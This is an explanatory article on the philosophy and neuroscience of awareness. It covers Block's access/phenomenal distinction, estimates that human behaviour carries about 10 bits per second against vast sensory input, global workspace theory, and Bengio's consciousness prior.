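# Awareness as a Small Part of the Information a System Uses, and Whether It Has a Sharp Boundary

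## What is the difference between using information and being aware of it?

Awareness is being conscious of a particular content, such as a sound, an itch or a thought. The brain also processes a great deal of information that a person is never aware of, and some of it affects what the person does. Philosophers and psychologists have long asked whether what a person is aware of is just the information that drives their decisions, and whether a sharp line separates that information from the rest.

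Suppose a driver on a road she knows well is going over an argument she had at work. She turns the wheel when the road bends and slows down when a van ahead brakes. Some miles later her attention returns to the road, and she can recall almost nothing of the last ten minutes. The philosopher David Armstrong used a case of this kind in 1968 to argue that people can perceive things without perceiving them consciously. Carruthers and Gennaro discuss it in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness*, and point out that the driver must have been seeing the road, or she would have crashed.

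Information influences a decision if changing it, with all else fixed, would change the decision. The bend in the road influenced the driver's steering in this sense, because she would have steered the other way if the road had curved left instead of right. The test does not depend on what she noticed. Room temperature influences a thermostat in the same sense, since a colder room would have made it switch the boiler on. Unaware processing is processing that uses information the subject is not aware of. If Armstrong is right, the driver steered this way for ten minutes.

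He may not be right. The driver may have seen the road consciously all along, but only at the edge of her attention, or she may have forgotten each moment as soon as it passed. Carruthers and Gennaro mention both possibilities in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The second is hard to rule out, because a person who never experienced the bend and a person who experienced it and forgot it a second later will give the same report at the end of the journey. The case shows that using information and being aware of it are different ideas, but it is much weaker evidence that this driver used information about the road without being aware of it.

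### Access and experience

The question is hard partly because "aware of the bend" can mean two things. In *On a confusion about a function of consciousness* (1995), the American philosopher Ned Block called consciousness a "mongrel concept" because the word covers several phenomena, and he distinguished two of them.

Phenomenal consciousness is experience. A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, as there is when you smell coffee or have a toothache. Block admits that he cannot define this without circularity, so he can only offer near-synonyms and examples (seeing, hearing, pain, emotions and thoughts) and hope that the reader understands what he means.

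Block calls a state access-conscious if a representation of its content is poised for use as a premise in reasoning and for the rational control of action and speech. Meeting all three conditions is sufficient, but he does not require all three. He considers speech the least important because he wants to allow that chimpanzees have access-conscious states, although a spoken report is often the best practical sign of such states in people. He specifies "rational" control to exclude cases where information only influences a forced guess.

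Whether a state is access-conscious depends on what the rest of the system can do with it, so the same thought can be accessible now and inaccessible in an hour. Block compares such a thought to his car, which is accessible to him until his wife takes it. He thinks experience doesn't depend on the rest of the system in this way, and that every pain has to feel like pain whatever the sufferer can or can't do with the information.

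Block uses invented cases to show that either access consciousness or phenomenal consciousness could in principle occur without the other. One is based on blindsight, in which patients with damage to the visual cortex say they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet guess correctly about what is there. Block imagines a "superblindsight" patient who doesn't need to be prompted to guess. The knowledge that there is an X on the left pops into her head, and she can reason from it and act on it, but she insists that she has no visual experience of the X. Her visual information would be access-conscious without being phenomenally conscious. Block doesn't claim that any such patient exists.

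Block also gives a more ordinary example of the reverse case, experience without access. Two people are deep in conversation while a pneumatic drill runs outside. At noon, one of them suddenly realises that the noise has been there for some time. On Block's account, she experienced it all along but gained access to it only at noon.

The philosopher David Chalmers disagrees with Block about the drill. In *Availability* (1997), his reply to Block, he says that the information was accessible to her the whole time, even though she hadn't accessed it. He counts information as available if many different processes could use it, whether or not any does so now. Block's own definition contains the word "poised", which Stoljar's *In Praise of Poise* takes to mean being disposed to do something in a certain way. On that reading, it isn't obvious that the drill noise failed Block's test before noon.

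The driver example raises the same difficulty. If a passenger had asked her which way the road was bending, she would probably have answered at once. The information may have been available to her throughout, or it may have become available only when the question drew her attention to the road. Chalmers tries to handle this by requiring *direct* availability, which excludes contents that a person could retrieve only with effort, but he gives no rule for how much effort is too much.

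The definition goes back to an earlier paper. *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness* (Chalmers, 1995) proposed keeping the word "consciousness" for experience and using "awareness" for a purely functional property, "direct availability for global control". The contents of awareness in this sense are those that central systems can access and use to guide a wide range of behaviour. In creatures with language, they are roughly what the creature could report. Most people use "aware" more loosely, for access, experience or both, and a claim about awareness can be true of one but not the other.

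Chalmers thinks that in familiar cases experience and the availability of information go together, down to fine detail. For example, the colours people experience vary in hue, saturation and intensity, and the visual system also analyses light along three axes. But he denies that availability explains experience. He argues that even if someone described every function the brain performs, including how it makes information available and produces reports, it would still make sense to ask why any of this comes with an experience. By contrast, if someone understood how DNA stores and transmits hereditary information but still asked why it is a gene, they would be misunderstanding the word "gene".

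The proposal to identify awareness with information available for decisions is close to true by definition if "awareness" means access, and the remaining work is to find the mechanism. If "awareness" means experience, the proposal is a substantial claim that many philosophers reject. Chalmers thinks that something near direct availability for global control may accompany experience in every case we know of, but he declines to say that it *is* experience. Block treats access and experience as distinct, though he concedes that access is a good candidate for anyone who wants to reduce experience to something functional.

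Confusing the meanings also produces bad arguments, including Block's main target. The argument is that because a patient who is not conscious of a stimulus fails to reason about it or act on it spontaneously, the function of experience must be to make information usable. But such a patient lacks access as well as (apparently) experience, and the missing access already explains the failure. Block doesn't deny that experience has a function, but he says this argument can't show what it is. Atkinson and Davies (1995) replied in *Consciousness without conflation* that cognitive psychologists were less confused than Block supposed. They argued that some of the reasoning he attacked becomes plausible if we grant the everyday assumption that experience and access are connected.

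Availability also differs from influence, since either can occur without the other. The amount of light reaching the eye influences the size of the pupil, but a person cannot consult this reflex or reason from it. She can, however, report a faint ringing in her ears and decide to see a doctor about it, even though on most days it may not change anything she does.

### Wakefulness, attention and thinking about oneself

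The word "consciousness" is also used for several other things, including being awake. Neurologists distinguish arousal, or how alert a person is, from awareness of her surroundings (Le Moyne College, *PSY 448 Clinical Neuropsychology*). Patients in a vegetative state go through cycles of sleep and moderate arousal with no awareness of their surroundings, while dreamers are asleep but still have experiences. The driver was awake for the whole journey, so her wakefulness doesn't help us decide whether she was aware of the bend.

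The phrase "conscious of" is also ambiguous. When we say that a mouse stays in its hole because it is conscious of the cat outside, we may mean only that it perceives the cat. This leaves open whether the perception is itself a conscious state. Carruthers and Gennaro suggest in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that we stop talking about creatures this way.

Attention is the selection of some information for fuller processing at the expense of the rest. It affects awareness, as when a person turns her attention to the feel of her shirt collar and her experience changes. In Block's description, the feel was already in the background of her experience, and attention brought it to the foreground. Attention would then be a way of changing what one is aware of, not the same thing as awareness. A reader who thinks there was no feel until she attended to it is likely to think the two are much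 more closely related.

Self-awareness requires more than awareness. Someone in pain can be aware of it without thinking of themselves as a person with a past and a future. *Identifying Consciousness in Other Creatures* (Heredia Cedillo, Lambert and Morsella, 2024) uses nausea, breathlessness and yellow afterimages as its examples of consciousness because it focuses on the most basic kind, an experience of any sort, and sets aside the more elaborate "narrative self".

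Metacognition means judging or monitoring one's own mental states, as when a person feels sure that she knows an actor's name before she can produce it. Some metacognition may happen without awareness. When the solution to a problem suddenly comes to someone, some process must have checked the intermediate steps for relevance, but the person was aware of neither the steps nor the checking. The entry on higher-order theories in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science uses this kind of case to distinguish metacognition from the awareness of one's own states that those theories require.

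### Two claims, and why they are separate

People who write about the limits of awareness often claim both that awareness includes only a small subset of the information a brain uses and that this subset has no sharp boundary.

In *New Essays on Human Understanding*, finished around 1704, the German philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz argued that the mind is full of *petites perceptions*, perceptions too faint or confused for us to notice. His best-known example, discussed in Lang-Balestra's *La teoría de las "petites perceptions insensibles" de Leibniz*, is the roar of the sea. We hear the roar, so we must in some way hear each wave, though we could never pick one out. Leibniz also believed that nature makes no leaps, and that noticeable perceptions grow by degrees out of unnoticeable ones. In the 1860s, the physicist and physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz held that seeing how far away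 a tree is takes something like an inference from the pattern of light on the retina, and that the viewer is aware of the conclusion but not the premises. Behaviourist psychologists largely set these ideas aside in the first half of the twentieth century. The subject returned with cognitive psychology, in work such as Tim Shallice's 1972 paper on the functions of consciousness and Bernard Baars's 1988 global workspace theory, which holds that we are aware of what is in a small shared store that many specialised processes can draw on. Chalmers lists both among the proposals that explain how information becomes available for control.

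Leibniz believed that we are aware of only a small part of the information we use and that awareness has no sharp boundary. These beliefs fit together well, but neither follows from the other. A small group can have a sharp boundary, like the nine justices of the United States Supreme Court, and a large group can have a vague one, like Americans who are not rich. Perhaps the brain lets through one content at a time, through a gate that is either open or shut, in which case awareness would be very small and have a sharp boundary. Or most of what the brain does may involve some awareness, which diminishes without ever quite ending, in which case awareness would be large and have no boundary. Awareness could also be small with a vague boundary or large with a sharp one. Evidence that people are aware of very little therefore does not show that the boundary is vague, and showing that awareness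 fades in gradually would not settle how large it is.

Awareness can come in degrees and still have a sharp boundary, just as water warms by degrees but, at a given pressure, boils at a definite temperature. A blurred boundary requires borderline cases, in which it is neither definitely true nor definitely false that the person is aware of something. Whether such cases exist may depend on whether "awareness" means access or experience. Block says that access "comes in various degrees and kinds" and that the concept of it is to a substantial extent indeterminate. This makes borderline cases of access plausible, but it doesn't follow that there are borderline cases of experience.

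Whether the contents of awareness are a subset of the information used, as the first claim says, depends on what "use" means. In a loose sense, the brain uses whatever it processes. It has processed everything a person is aware of, so the contents of awareness must be part of the information used. In a stricter sense, information is used only if it influences a decision, and the ringing in the ears is a counterexample on any day when she is aware of it but it makes no difference to what she does. Awareness and the information that influences decisions would then overlap only partly, because each would include some information that the other doesn't. The version of the claim that observation could support or undermine is about how much of the information that influences her decisions she is aware of.

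The claim that awareness is a small part of the information a system uses also requires a unit, such as the bit. A bit is the amount of information needed to settle a choice between two equally likely alternatives, such as heads or tails on a fair coin. Each additional bit doubles the number of alternatives that can be distinguished, so three bits pick out one of eight and ten bits pick out one of 1,024. If awareness has no sharp boundary, anyone counting its bits has to decide where to stop, and different stopping points will give different totals. The claim can still hold if the total is small at every reasonable stopping point.

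## How much of the information in a brain is a person aware of?

Most estimates of how little people are aware of compare how many bits per second reach the senses with how many a person's behaviour carries. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024), a review of measurements made over most of a century, gives about a billion bits per second for the senses and about 10 for behaviour.

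### Ten bits per second

Throughput is the rate at which a person's choices or responses carry information. Take a fast typist copying a manuscript. She types 120 words a minute, or 2 a second, and a word has about 5 characters, so she strikes 10 keys a second. If all 26 letters were equally likely at every point, each keystroke would carry nearly 5 bits. But English is so predictable that a reader can often guess the next letter, and Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated in 1951 that each character adds only about 1 bit. The typist's throughput is therefore

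2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s.

Typists depend on this predictability and slow down sharply when they copy random letters. Meister restated the result in an interview with The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, saying that the typist could produce any of about 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second.

She also does many things that the calculation ignores. She hits some keys harder than others, blinks and occasionally yawns. Zheng and Meister treat nearly all of this as noise because it makes no difference to the text. They need some such rule, because the entropy of a person's movements (the uncertainty, in bits, about which one comes next) keeps growing as one measures the movements more finely. A task settles which differences count. Throughput is then based on

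I = H(A) − H(A|C),

where H(A) is the entropy of the person's actions and H(A|C) is the entropy that remains once we know the context, including the task. Suppose one of eight lamps lights up at random and she has to press the matching key. Her key presses have an entropy of 3 bits. If she never makes a mistake, anyone who knows which lamp is lit also knows which key she will press, so H(A|C) is zero and each press carries 3 bits. If she ignores the lamps and presses keys at random, H(A|C) is 3 bits as well and her presses carry nothing.

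In 1952, the psychologist William Hick measured how quickly people reacted when one of two to ten lamps lit up. Reaction times rose with the logarithm of the number of lamps, so each extra bit of information added about the same amount of time. In a similar experiment a year later, Ray Hyman found a rate of about 5 bits/s.

Slow fingers don't seem to be the only reason these rates are low. Zheng and Meister checked this using blindfolded speedcubing, in which a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. One record solve took 12.78 seconds, including about 5.5 seconds of inspection. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so the competitor took in 65 bits in 5.5 seconds, or 11.8 bits/s, while hardly moving. Competitors tend to spend about as long inspecting the cube as turning it, which would be odd if their hands limited their speed. Having to remember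 the cube doesn't seem to be the limit either. In another contest, players memorise the order of a shuffled pack of cards and recall it five minutes after first seeing it. A pack has about 2²²⁶ possible orders, and the 2018 record holder inspected it for 12.74 seconds, which gives about 18 bits/s.

The rates that they collected run from about 5 to 50 bits/s:

| Activity | Estimated rate (bits/s) |
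|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits for five minutes | 4.9 |
| Responding to one of several lamps | about 5 |
| Playing Tetris at the highest rank | about 7 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Moving the arm quickly between targets | 10–12 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube | 11.8 |
| Listening to English | about 13 |
| Memorising a pack of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Speaking (17 languages) | 39 |
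| Recognising drawings of objects | 30–50 |

The highest figures depend most on their assumptions. The figure for drawings comes from a 1956 experiment in which people saw 16 line drawings for half a second, and most people recognised two. George Sziklai, who ran it, treated each answer as a choice from a thousand nouns, which is 10 bits, so two answers in half a second make 40 bits/s. A longer list of nouns would have given a higher rate. The figure for speech depends on whether it is measured in sounds or words. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison Between Animal Communications and Human Spoken Language* (2025) cites the same 39 bits/s for speech sounds but only about 13 bits/s for words.

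Other experiments gave rates below 10 bits/s. Wu, Dufford and colleagues (2016), in *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task*, varied how uncertain the stimuli were and how long people saw them, and estimated a capacity of 3 to 4 bits/s. In *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, people pointing with a computer mouse reached 4.8 to 6.4 bits/s.

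People also probably do not have one fixed rate. Lam and Zénon (2021), in *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking*, note that the evidence for a constant rate came from simple choice tasks like Hick's. They studied tasks in which people continuously match their movements to what they see, and separated the part of the movement that people could predict from the part that corrected errors. The information in the corrections increased with the difficulty of the task. Ten bits per second is best treated as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

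### A billion bits per second

The estimate for the senses is based on the eye. A cone, one of the light-sensitive cells that people use in daylight, responds to light with a voltage that can vary over about 100 millivolts. Random fluctuations in the voltage are about 1 millivolt, and the voltage can change about 20 times a second. The standard formula for the capacity of a noisy channel uses the ratio of signal to noise in power, which is the square of the ratio in voltage, so one cone can carry up to

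20 × log₂(100²) ≈ 270 bits/s.

The eye has about 6 million cones, which together produce 1.6 billion bits/s. Zheng and Meister round this to one billion and divide it by the information rate of behaviour, 10 bits/s, to get a ratio of 100 million to one, which they call the "sifting number".

The ratio depends on where one measures. The optic nerve has about a million fibres. If each fires 50 times a second and each firing carries 2 bits, the nerve carries 100 megabits per second, so the retina has already reduced the signal by a factor of ten or more.

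The comparison is also uneven, because Zheng and Meister allowed for the predictability of English when they counted what the typist puts out, but not for the predictability of scenes when they counted what her eyes take in. The 1.6 gigabits is what the cones could carry if each received its own rapidly changing signal. Zheng and Meister acknowledge that sensory cells rarely work at capacity, and in an ordinary scene neighbouring cones receive much the same light. Digital video shows roughly how much this matters. *Why the Brain Cannot Be a Digital Computer* (2025) calculates that uncompressed high-definition video, at almost 50 million bits a frame and thirty frames a second, takes 1.5 gigabits per second, close to the figure for the cones. Compression reduces this to about 8 megabits per second without a difference that most viewers can see, partly by dropping detail that they would miss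 anyway. Allowing for the predictability of scenes might therefore shrink the ratio a hundredfold, though 8 megabits per second is still 800,000 times as much as 10 bits per second.

### The outer and the inner brain

Zheng and Meister describe the brain as working in two modes. The "outer" brain deals with the senses and muscles, and handles millions of signals in parallel. For example, the primary visual cortex analyses small patches of the visual field in about 10,000 similar modules at once. The "inner" brain combines a few bits from these signals with goals and memories, and decides what to do next. It seems to handle one task at a time. Chess players would gain a great deal from examining several lines of play at once, but even grandmasters consider them one after another.

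Zheng and Meister can't explain why the inner brain is so slow. A single neuron in the cortex can transmit about 10 bits/s, as much as the whole person, and the prefrontal cortex has about a billion neurons. The tasks also don't seem to require many neurons. One simulated circuit that reproduces many features of simple decisions has only 2,000 neurons. AlexNet, an artificial network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, has 650,000 units, equivalent to a few square millimetres of cortex. They speculate that the inner brain may need its neurons to switch rapidly between thousands of small tasks, such as checking a mirror or reading a road sign.

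The inner and outer brain don't correspond to aware and unaware processing. The colours and textures that people see depend on the visual areas of the outer brain, and a person need not be aware of how her inner brain combines goals and memories into a choice. Zheng and Meister presume that the information rate falls in several steps, "along some graded continuum", with the retina as one of the first. They don't propose a sharp border between the two modes, and their bit counts don't show where awareness begins, if it begins at a definite point.

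### The older figures

Before 2024, the most familiar estimates were that the senses take in 11 million bits per second and that a person is conscious of some tens of bits per second. The Danish science writer Tor Nørretranders popularized them in *The User Illusion*, first published in Danish in 1991. He took them from the German physiologist Manfred Zimmermann, who had estimated the sensory input from the number of nerve connections leaving each sense organ and the signals each could carry. The eyes accounted for 10 million bits per second, and the skin for most of the rest. The estimate for consciousness, about 40 bits per second for vision, came from psychological experiments on how quickly people could take in and respond to information.

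These figures and the newer ones conflict less than they appear to. They were measured at different points, since Zimmermann counted what leaves the eye and Zheng and Meister counted what the cones could register. Zimmermann's 40 bits/s is also within the range of Zheng and Meister's table. The older "bandwidth of consciousness" was also a measure of performance, so it isn't an independent count of what people experience.

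Recent papers still use both of the older numbers. *Discrete scaling and criticality in a chain of adaptive excitable integrators* (2022) puts total sensory input at about 10 million bits/s. *You Are in Control of Your State* (2026) gives 40 to 60 bits/s for the output of conscious cognition and compares it with 100 billion sensory events per second, a gap of "roughly nine orders of magnitude". But those events are nerve firings, not bits, so dividing one figure by the other doesn't give the fraction of information that becomes conscious.

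### What the ten bits leave out

Reports of the new estimate often treated it as a measure of the mind as a whole. Scientific American wrote that the brain's thoughts "putter along" at 10 bits per second. In Caltech's press release, *Thinking Slowly*, Meister himself said that people extract 10 bits from their senses and use them to "perceive the world around us and make decisions". (The release also put the input at a trillion bits, a thousand times the figure in the paper.)

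Zheng and Meister measured how much information people's actions carry about a task. This can include information that a person isn't aware of and leave out information that she is aware of. The driver in the earlier example was going over an argument as she followed a familiar road. Every bend she steered around contributed to her throughput, whether or not she was aware of it. The argument contributed nothing, although she was certainly aware of it. Likewise, a skilled typist may not be aware of individual keystrokes, but they count towards her 10 bits. If her back aches while she types, the ache doesn't count as long as she types the same text.

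Zheng and Meister argue that the rich detail people seem to see everywhere in a scene, which 10 bits/s could not convey, is an illusion known as subjective inflation. Sharpness and colour vision fall off steeply a few degrees from the centre of gaze. People don't notice because whenever they wonder about some part of the scene, they look at it and find it sharp. A reader can check the loss of sharpness by staring at one letter on a page and trying to identify the letters on either side. Dinner guests who close their eyes also remember little of the table in front of them.

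This is good evidence that people take in less detail than they think, but it doesn't show that experience contains only 10 bits/s. A blurred view of a room still contains a lot of information, and a guest who can't describe the table with her eyes closed may have seen it and forgotten it. George Sperling's experiments with briefly flashed letters led some researchers to conclude that people see more than they can report, though others dispute this.

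People also feel that they have far more thoughts than they can express. Zheng and Meister suggest that this is because a person could do or think any of about a thousand things in the next second, and mistakes this for being able to do them all at once. The game of Twenty Questions supports their view. If a player can pick any of a million things within a few seconds, and twenty yes-or-no questions are enough to identify her pick, she has made a choice of 20 bits in those few seconds. However, this measures only thoughts that she selects and then answers questions about. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds*, a discussion of brain implants, accepts the measurements but says that they leave open whether a faster stream of plans or meanings runs internally. The measurements all come from people using their ordinary bodies to do a set task.

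Zheng and Meister have a weaker reply to the objection that people unconsciously absorb a great deal of information that they can't report, for example when the visual system adjusts to the scenes it meets in early life. They cite experiments on kittens raised among vertical stripes. The edges a kitten sees can normally have any orientation across 180 degrees, but in the striped room they were confined to a range of about 40 degrees, and the kittens' visual cortex partly reorganised itself as a result. Even if it had adapted perfectly, it would have learned only log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits. Zheng and Meister argue that other statistics of natural scenes are just as compact, because they are much the same in every part of the visual field.

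This may well be right about what the visual system learns over months, but the brain also uses information that it doesn't store. When someone trips on a kerb, signals from her feet, joints and inner ears change the commands to her muscles within a fraction of a second, even if she remembers none of those signals. The kitten calculation doesn't help estimate how much of this information there is.

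Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times (2024) that including the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk and recover from a trip in the estimate would give "a vastly higher bit rate". But he found the argument for the estimate "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks. He and Andrew Pruszynski published a response, *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second*, in *Nature Neuroscience* in 2025. Cook (2026), in *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons, and cell fate*, cites it as an example of the resistance to the estimate.

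Paradromics, a company that makes brain implants and so has an interest in high data rates, has roughly estimated the information rate of the body's movements. It takes 14 groups of joints, gives each one 10 possible positions and samples them 10 times a second. Each position is worth log₂(10), or 3.3 bits, so the total is about 465 bits/s. This is an estimate of the information needed to describe the body's posture. The real figure could be higher, because joints can take far more than 10 positions, or lower, because the calculation treats every reading as unpredictable. A knee's position is easy to predict from where it was a tenth of a second earlier and from what the hip is doing.

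Jiang explains how a rate of 10 bits/s can coexist with such complicated movement. Someone solving a Rubik's cube makes only a few choices a second, such as which face to turn. Each turn also requires steadying the grip, coordinating muscles and correcting for what the fingertips feel. Trained motor programs, the spinal cord and the cerebellum do much of this work, and the mechanics of the cube do some of it. Zheng and Meister count only the choice of turn. Sauerbrei's objection therefore doesn't undermine their estimate of task throughput, but it does rule out the stronger claim that the brain uses only 10 bits per second.

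### Limits on items and on doing two things at once

Some evidence for a narrow limit doesn't depend on counting bits. Working memory is the ability to keep information in mind for a few seconds while using it, as when someone repeats a phone number on the way to the phone. The psychologist George Miller's classic estimate of its capacity, which *Artificial Stupidity* repeats in its survey of human limits, was seven items, plus or minus two. Later work, especially by Nelson Cowan, put the limit nearer four when people can't rehearse or group the items.

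Miller's 1956 article also shows why bits are a poor unit for this limit. People can repeat back about nine binary digits (9 bits) or about five short words drawn from a list of a thousand (about 50 bits). The number of items falls by less than half, while the amount of information rises more than fivefold. Someone who has practiced reading each group of three binary digits as a single number can remember far more digits, though still only a handful of numbers.

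People are also slow to make two decisions at once. In a typical experiment, a participant uses one hand to press one key for a high tone and another for a low tone, and uses her other hand to respond to a letter on a screen. If the letter follows the tone closely, she responds to it late, and the shorter the gap, the longer the delay. Psychologists call this the psychological refractory period. The usual explanation is that the brain can take in the letter while it is still dealing with the tone but can't choose the second response until it has chosen the first.

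Neither finding measures awareness directly. The working memory limit applies to what people can retain, which may be less than they were aware of a moment earlier. The participant in the two-task experiment normally hears the tone and sees the letter, so her delay comes from deciding rather than noticing. The attentional blink is closer to a limit on awareness. When two targets appear within about half a second of each other in a rapid stream of images, people often fail to report the second one. Together these results show that several processes people use for reasoning and report can handle very little at a time, which matters most if awareness means access.

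### How small the fraction is

People performing a task act on a tiny fraction of the information that reaches their senses, according to all the published figures. Even the lowest estimate of sensory input, 10 million bits/s, is 200,000 times the highest rate in Zheng and Meister's table.

The fraction that people are aware of is much less certain. *Why the Brain Cannot Be a Digital Computer*, which defends a contentious thesis about consciousness, estimates that specifying a single visual frame that a person could consciously tell apart from others takes 10,000 to 50,000 bits. At its middle value of 25,000 bits and thirty frames a second, that makes 750,000 bits/s, or about a thirteenth of an input of 10 million bits/s. This is probably far too high. A video has to be sharp wherever the viewer might look, so the calculation includes detail that she could have noticed but didn't. But 10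 bits/s is no better as a count of experience, since it leaves out the backache and the argument at work. There is no agreed way to count the bits in an experience, so for now "one part in 100 million" describes people's behaviour rather than their awareness.

None of these ratios measures how much of the information that influences a person's decisions she is aware of. The sensory total includes a vast amount of information that never influences anything, and the 10 bits/s of behaviour can include information she used without being aware of it. To find out, researchers have to change something a person is unaware of and see whether her decision changes.

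## Which theories identify awareness with information available for decisions?

Global workspace theory comes closest to identifying awareness with the information that drives decisions. How close it comes depends on whether this means all the information that influences a decision, the information that many processes could use to make one, or only the information that a system is broadcasting (sending to many processes at once) at that moment.

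An invented example shows how different these can be. A delivery robot holds 1,000 bits and is about to turn left or right at a junction. Twelve of the bits influence which way it turns. Four bits are in a small store that every process in the robot reads: whether there is an obstacle on the left, whether the battery is low, whether the parcel is fragile and whether it is raining. The robot can copy another 60 bits into the store whenever a process needs them.

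So 12 bits influence the turn, 64 are available, and the robot is broadcasting 4. The smaller groups don't fit entirely inside the larger ones. The rain bit is in the store but makes no difference at this junction. The other three bits in the store influence the turn, as do nine bits from the wheel sensors, which go straight to the steering and which no other process can read. The robot would therefore be aware of its wheels but not of the rain if awareness were influence, and the reverse if awareness were broadcast.

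The figure of 12 also depends on how much influence a bit must have to be counted. Suppose an engineer reverses one bit at a time and measures how much the robot's probability of turning left changes. Twelve bits might change it by at least 10 percentage points, 90 by at least 1 point, and only two by at least 50. Influence comes in degrees, and nothing about the robot makes 10 points the right cut-off. Reversing single bits can also miss some of the influence. If two sensors both report an obstacle, and either report is enough to stop the robot turning left, then reversing just one changes nothing, so the engineer would count neither, although together they are the reason the robot turns right.

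Chalmers identifies awareness with a version of availability, which he calls "direct availability for global control." Workspace theorists identify it with broadcast, in which information is sent to many parts of the system at once. Influence on a system is a poor criterion, because by that standard a thermostat would be aware of room temperature.

### The global workspace

Baars, who proposed global workspace theory, compared the mind to a theatre in which a large audience of specialised processes, each doing its own work in the dark, can see whatever is on a small lit stage. According to Mashour, Roelfsema and colleagues (2020), in *Conscious Processing and the Global Neuronal Workspace Hypothesis*, his central claim is that information a local process is already acting on becomes conscious only when the brain broadcasts it widely to the other processes.

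In *Qu'est-ce que la conscience et quels sont ses mécanismes cérébraux ?*, a lecture at the Collège de France, the French neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene (2026) gives the example of a driver who suddenly notices that her fuel light is on. The car has registered the low fuel too, since it switched the light on, but only the driver is aware of it. Dehaene explains that one program in a machine can hold a piece of information without the others using it. The driver can use the same information for almost anything, such as working out whether she will reach the next town, asking her passenger to look for a petrol station, or deciding to give up the detour she had planned.

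In 1998, Dehaene, Michel Kerszberg and Jean-Pierre Changeux built a small computer simulation of the mechanism. It performed the Stroop task, in which someone sees a colour word printed in ink of another colour, such as "blue" in green ink, and has to name the ink colour, which is hard because reading is automatic. In the simulation, specialised processors worked in parallel, one handling the word, another the colour and a third producing the spoken name. A separate set of workspace units connected to all the processors. Different patterns of activity among these units competed until one suppressed the rest. When the right pattern won, it amplified the colour processor and damped the word processor, so the network answered "green". Workspace activity was high while the network learned the task and after it made errors, and faded as the task became routine.

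Dehaene and Naccache (2001) turned this into a general theory of consciousness. They proposed that the workspace consists of neurons with long fibres that connect distant parts of the brain. These neurons are especially dense in the prefrontal cortex, but the workspace has no fixed anatomical edge, because different circuits join and leave it from moment to moment. The workspace links systems for perception, action, long-term memory, evaluation and attention. When attention selects a signal, workspace neurons amplify the circuit carrying it, and that circuit's output keeps the workspace neurons active. Workspace theorists call the onset of this self-sustaining activity ignition, and hold that it is sudden. After ignition, every connected system receives the content and can use it, though none has to.

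*Converging Intracranial Markers of Conscious Access*, which tested the model with electrodes inside patients' skulls, states that a visual feature becomes conscious "if and only if" three conditions are met: neurons in the visual areas explicitly represent the feature in their firing, their activity is strong and lasting enough to reach a wider network, and the combined activity then sustains itself across the brain. Information that fails any of these conditions remains unconscious, however useful it is.

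The theory therefore excludes a lot of information that people use all the time. We hear that a sound came from the left, but we are not aware of the tiny difference in arrival time between our ears that the brain uses to work out the direction. When someone multiplies 32 by 47 in her head, she is aware of the goal and of intermediate results such as 2 × 7 = 14, but not of how she got 14. Dehaene and Naccache think that recognising a face can proceed without awareness, even though it takes a great deal of computation, because the brain has dedicated circuits for it. Taking 8 from 21 is much simpler, but it requires conscious effort because most people have no such circuit for subtraction.

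Workspace theorists often say that consciousness is "global availability", but they count information as globally available only after it has entered the workspace. Their view therefore differs from Chalmers's, although it sounds similar. Dehaene distinguishes conscious contents from "preconscious" ones, which produce strong activity in the sensory areas but don't enter the workspace because attention is elsewhere. The robot's 60 spare bits are preconscious in roughly this sense. The noise of the pneumatic drill before noon in Block's example was presumably preconscious too, so on Dehaene's scheme the listener was not yet conscious of it, although she could have become conscious of it at any moment.

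### "Nothing more, nothing less"

Many scientists could accept all this as an account of how information becomes usable, but the leading workspace theorists go further. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, a commentary on research into an AI language model, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) write that the entry of information into the workspace is what we call being conscious of it, "nothing more, nothing less".

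Dehaene and Naccache intend their identification of awareness with available information to cover experience as well as access. They expect that once scientists understand the processing in enough detail, the question of why it feels like something will disappear. They regard the belief that something would still be missing as a form of vitalism, the old doctrine that living things need a special ingredient which no mechanism could supply. Mashour and colleagues, who include Dehaene and Changeux, are more cautious. They call the importance of the distinction between access and experience "hotly debated" and say they will generally discuss conscious access.

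The comparison with vitalism isn't decisive. Vitalists doubted that chemistry could explain things organisms do, such as growing and reproducing, and biologists answered them by showing how it does. But Chalmers's question about experience would remain even if the workspace explained everything the driver does about her fuel. Experiments are also of limited help. If broadcast and reported awareness always occurred together, that would fit equally well with broadcast being experience, causing it, or always accompanying it. The best argument for the identity claim is that it is simpler. If broadcast explains everything people do and say about their experiences, it is unclear what evidence could point to a further ingredient.

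### The consciousness prior

In *The Consciousness Prior* (2017), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio used the idea of a narrow conscious bottleneck to propose a way for machines to learn. A prior is an assumption that a designer builds into a learning system before it sees any data. Bengio suggested building in the assumption that useful statements about the world involve only a few things at a time. According to *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness* (2025), he drew on global workspace theory and on the distinction between fast, automatic thinking and slow, deliberate thinking.

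At each time step t, the machine receives an observation sₜ and updates a large internal state:

hₜ = F(sₜ, hₜ₋₁).

F is a recurrent neural network, which means that it takes its own previous state as an input along with the new observation. Bengio compares hₜ to the content of almost the whole brain. An attention mechanism then extracts a much smaller conscious state:

cₜ = C(hₜ, cₜ₋₁, zₜ).

Here cₜ is the content of a single thought, made up of a few elements of hₜ or combinations of them. It depends partly on the previous thought, cₜ₋₁, and partly on random noise, zₜ, so that the machine can explore several plans or interpretations of the same situation. For the robot, h would have 1,000 entries and c would have 4.

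Another network, the verifier, compares a thought from k steps ago with the present state and returns a number, V(hₜ, cₜ₋ₖ), which might be the estimated probability that the thought was true. A further network can turn thoughts into words:

uₜ = U(cₜ, uₜ₋₁).

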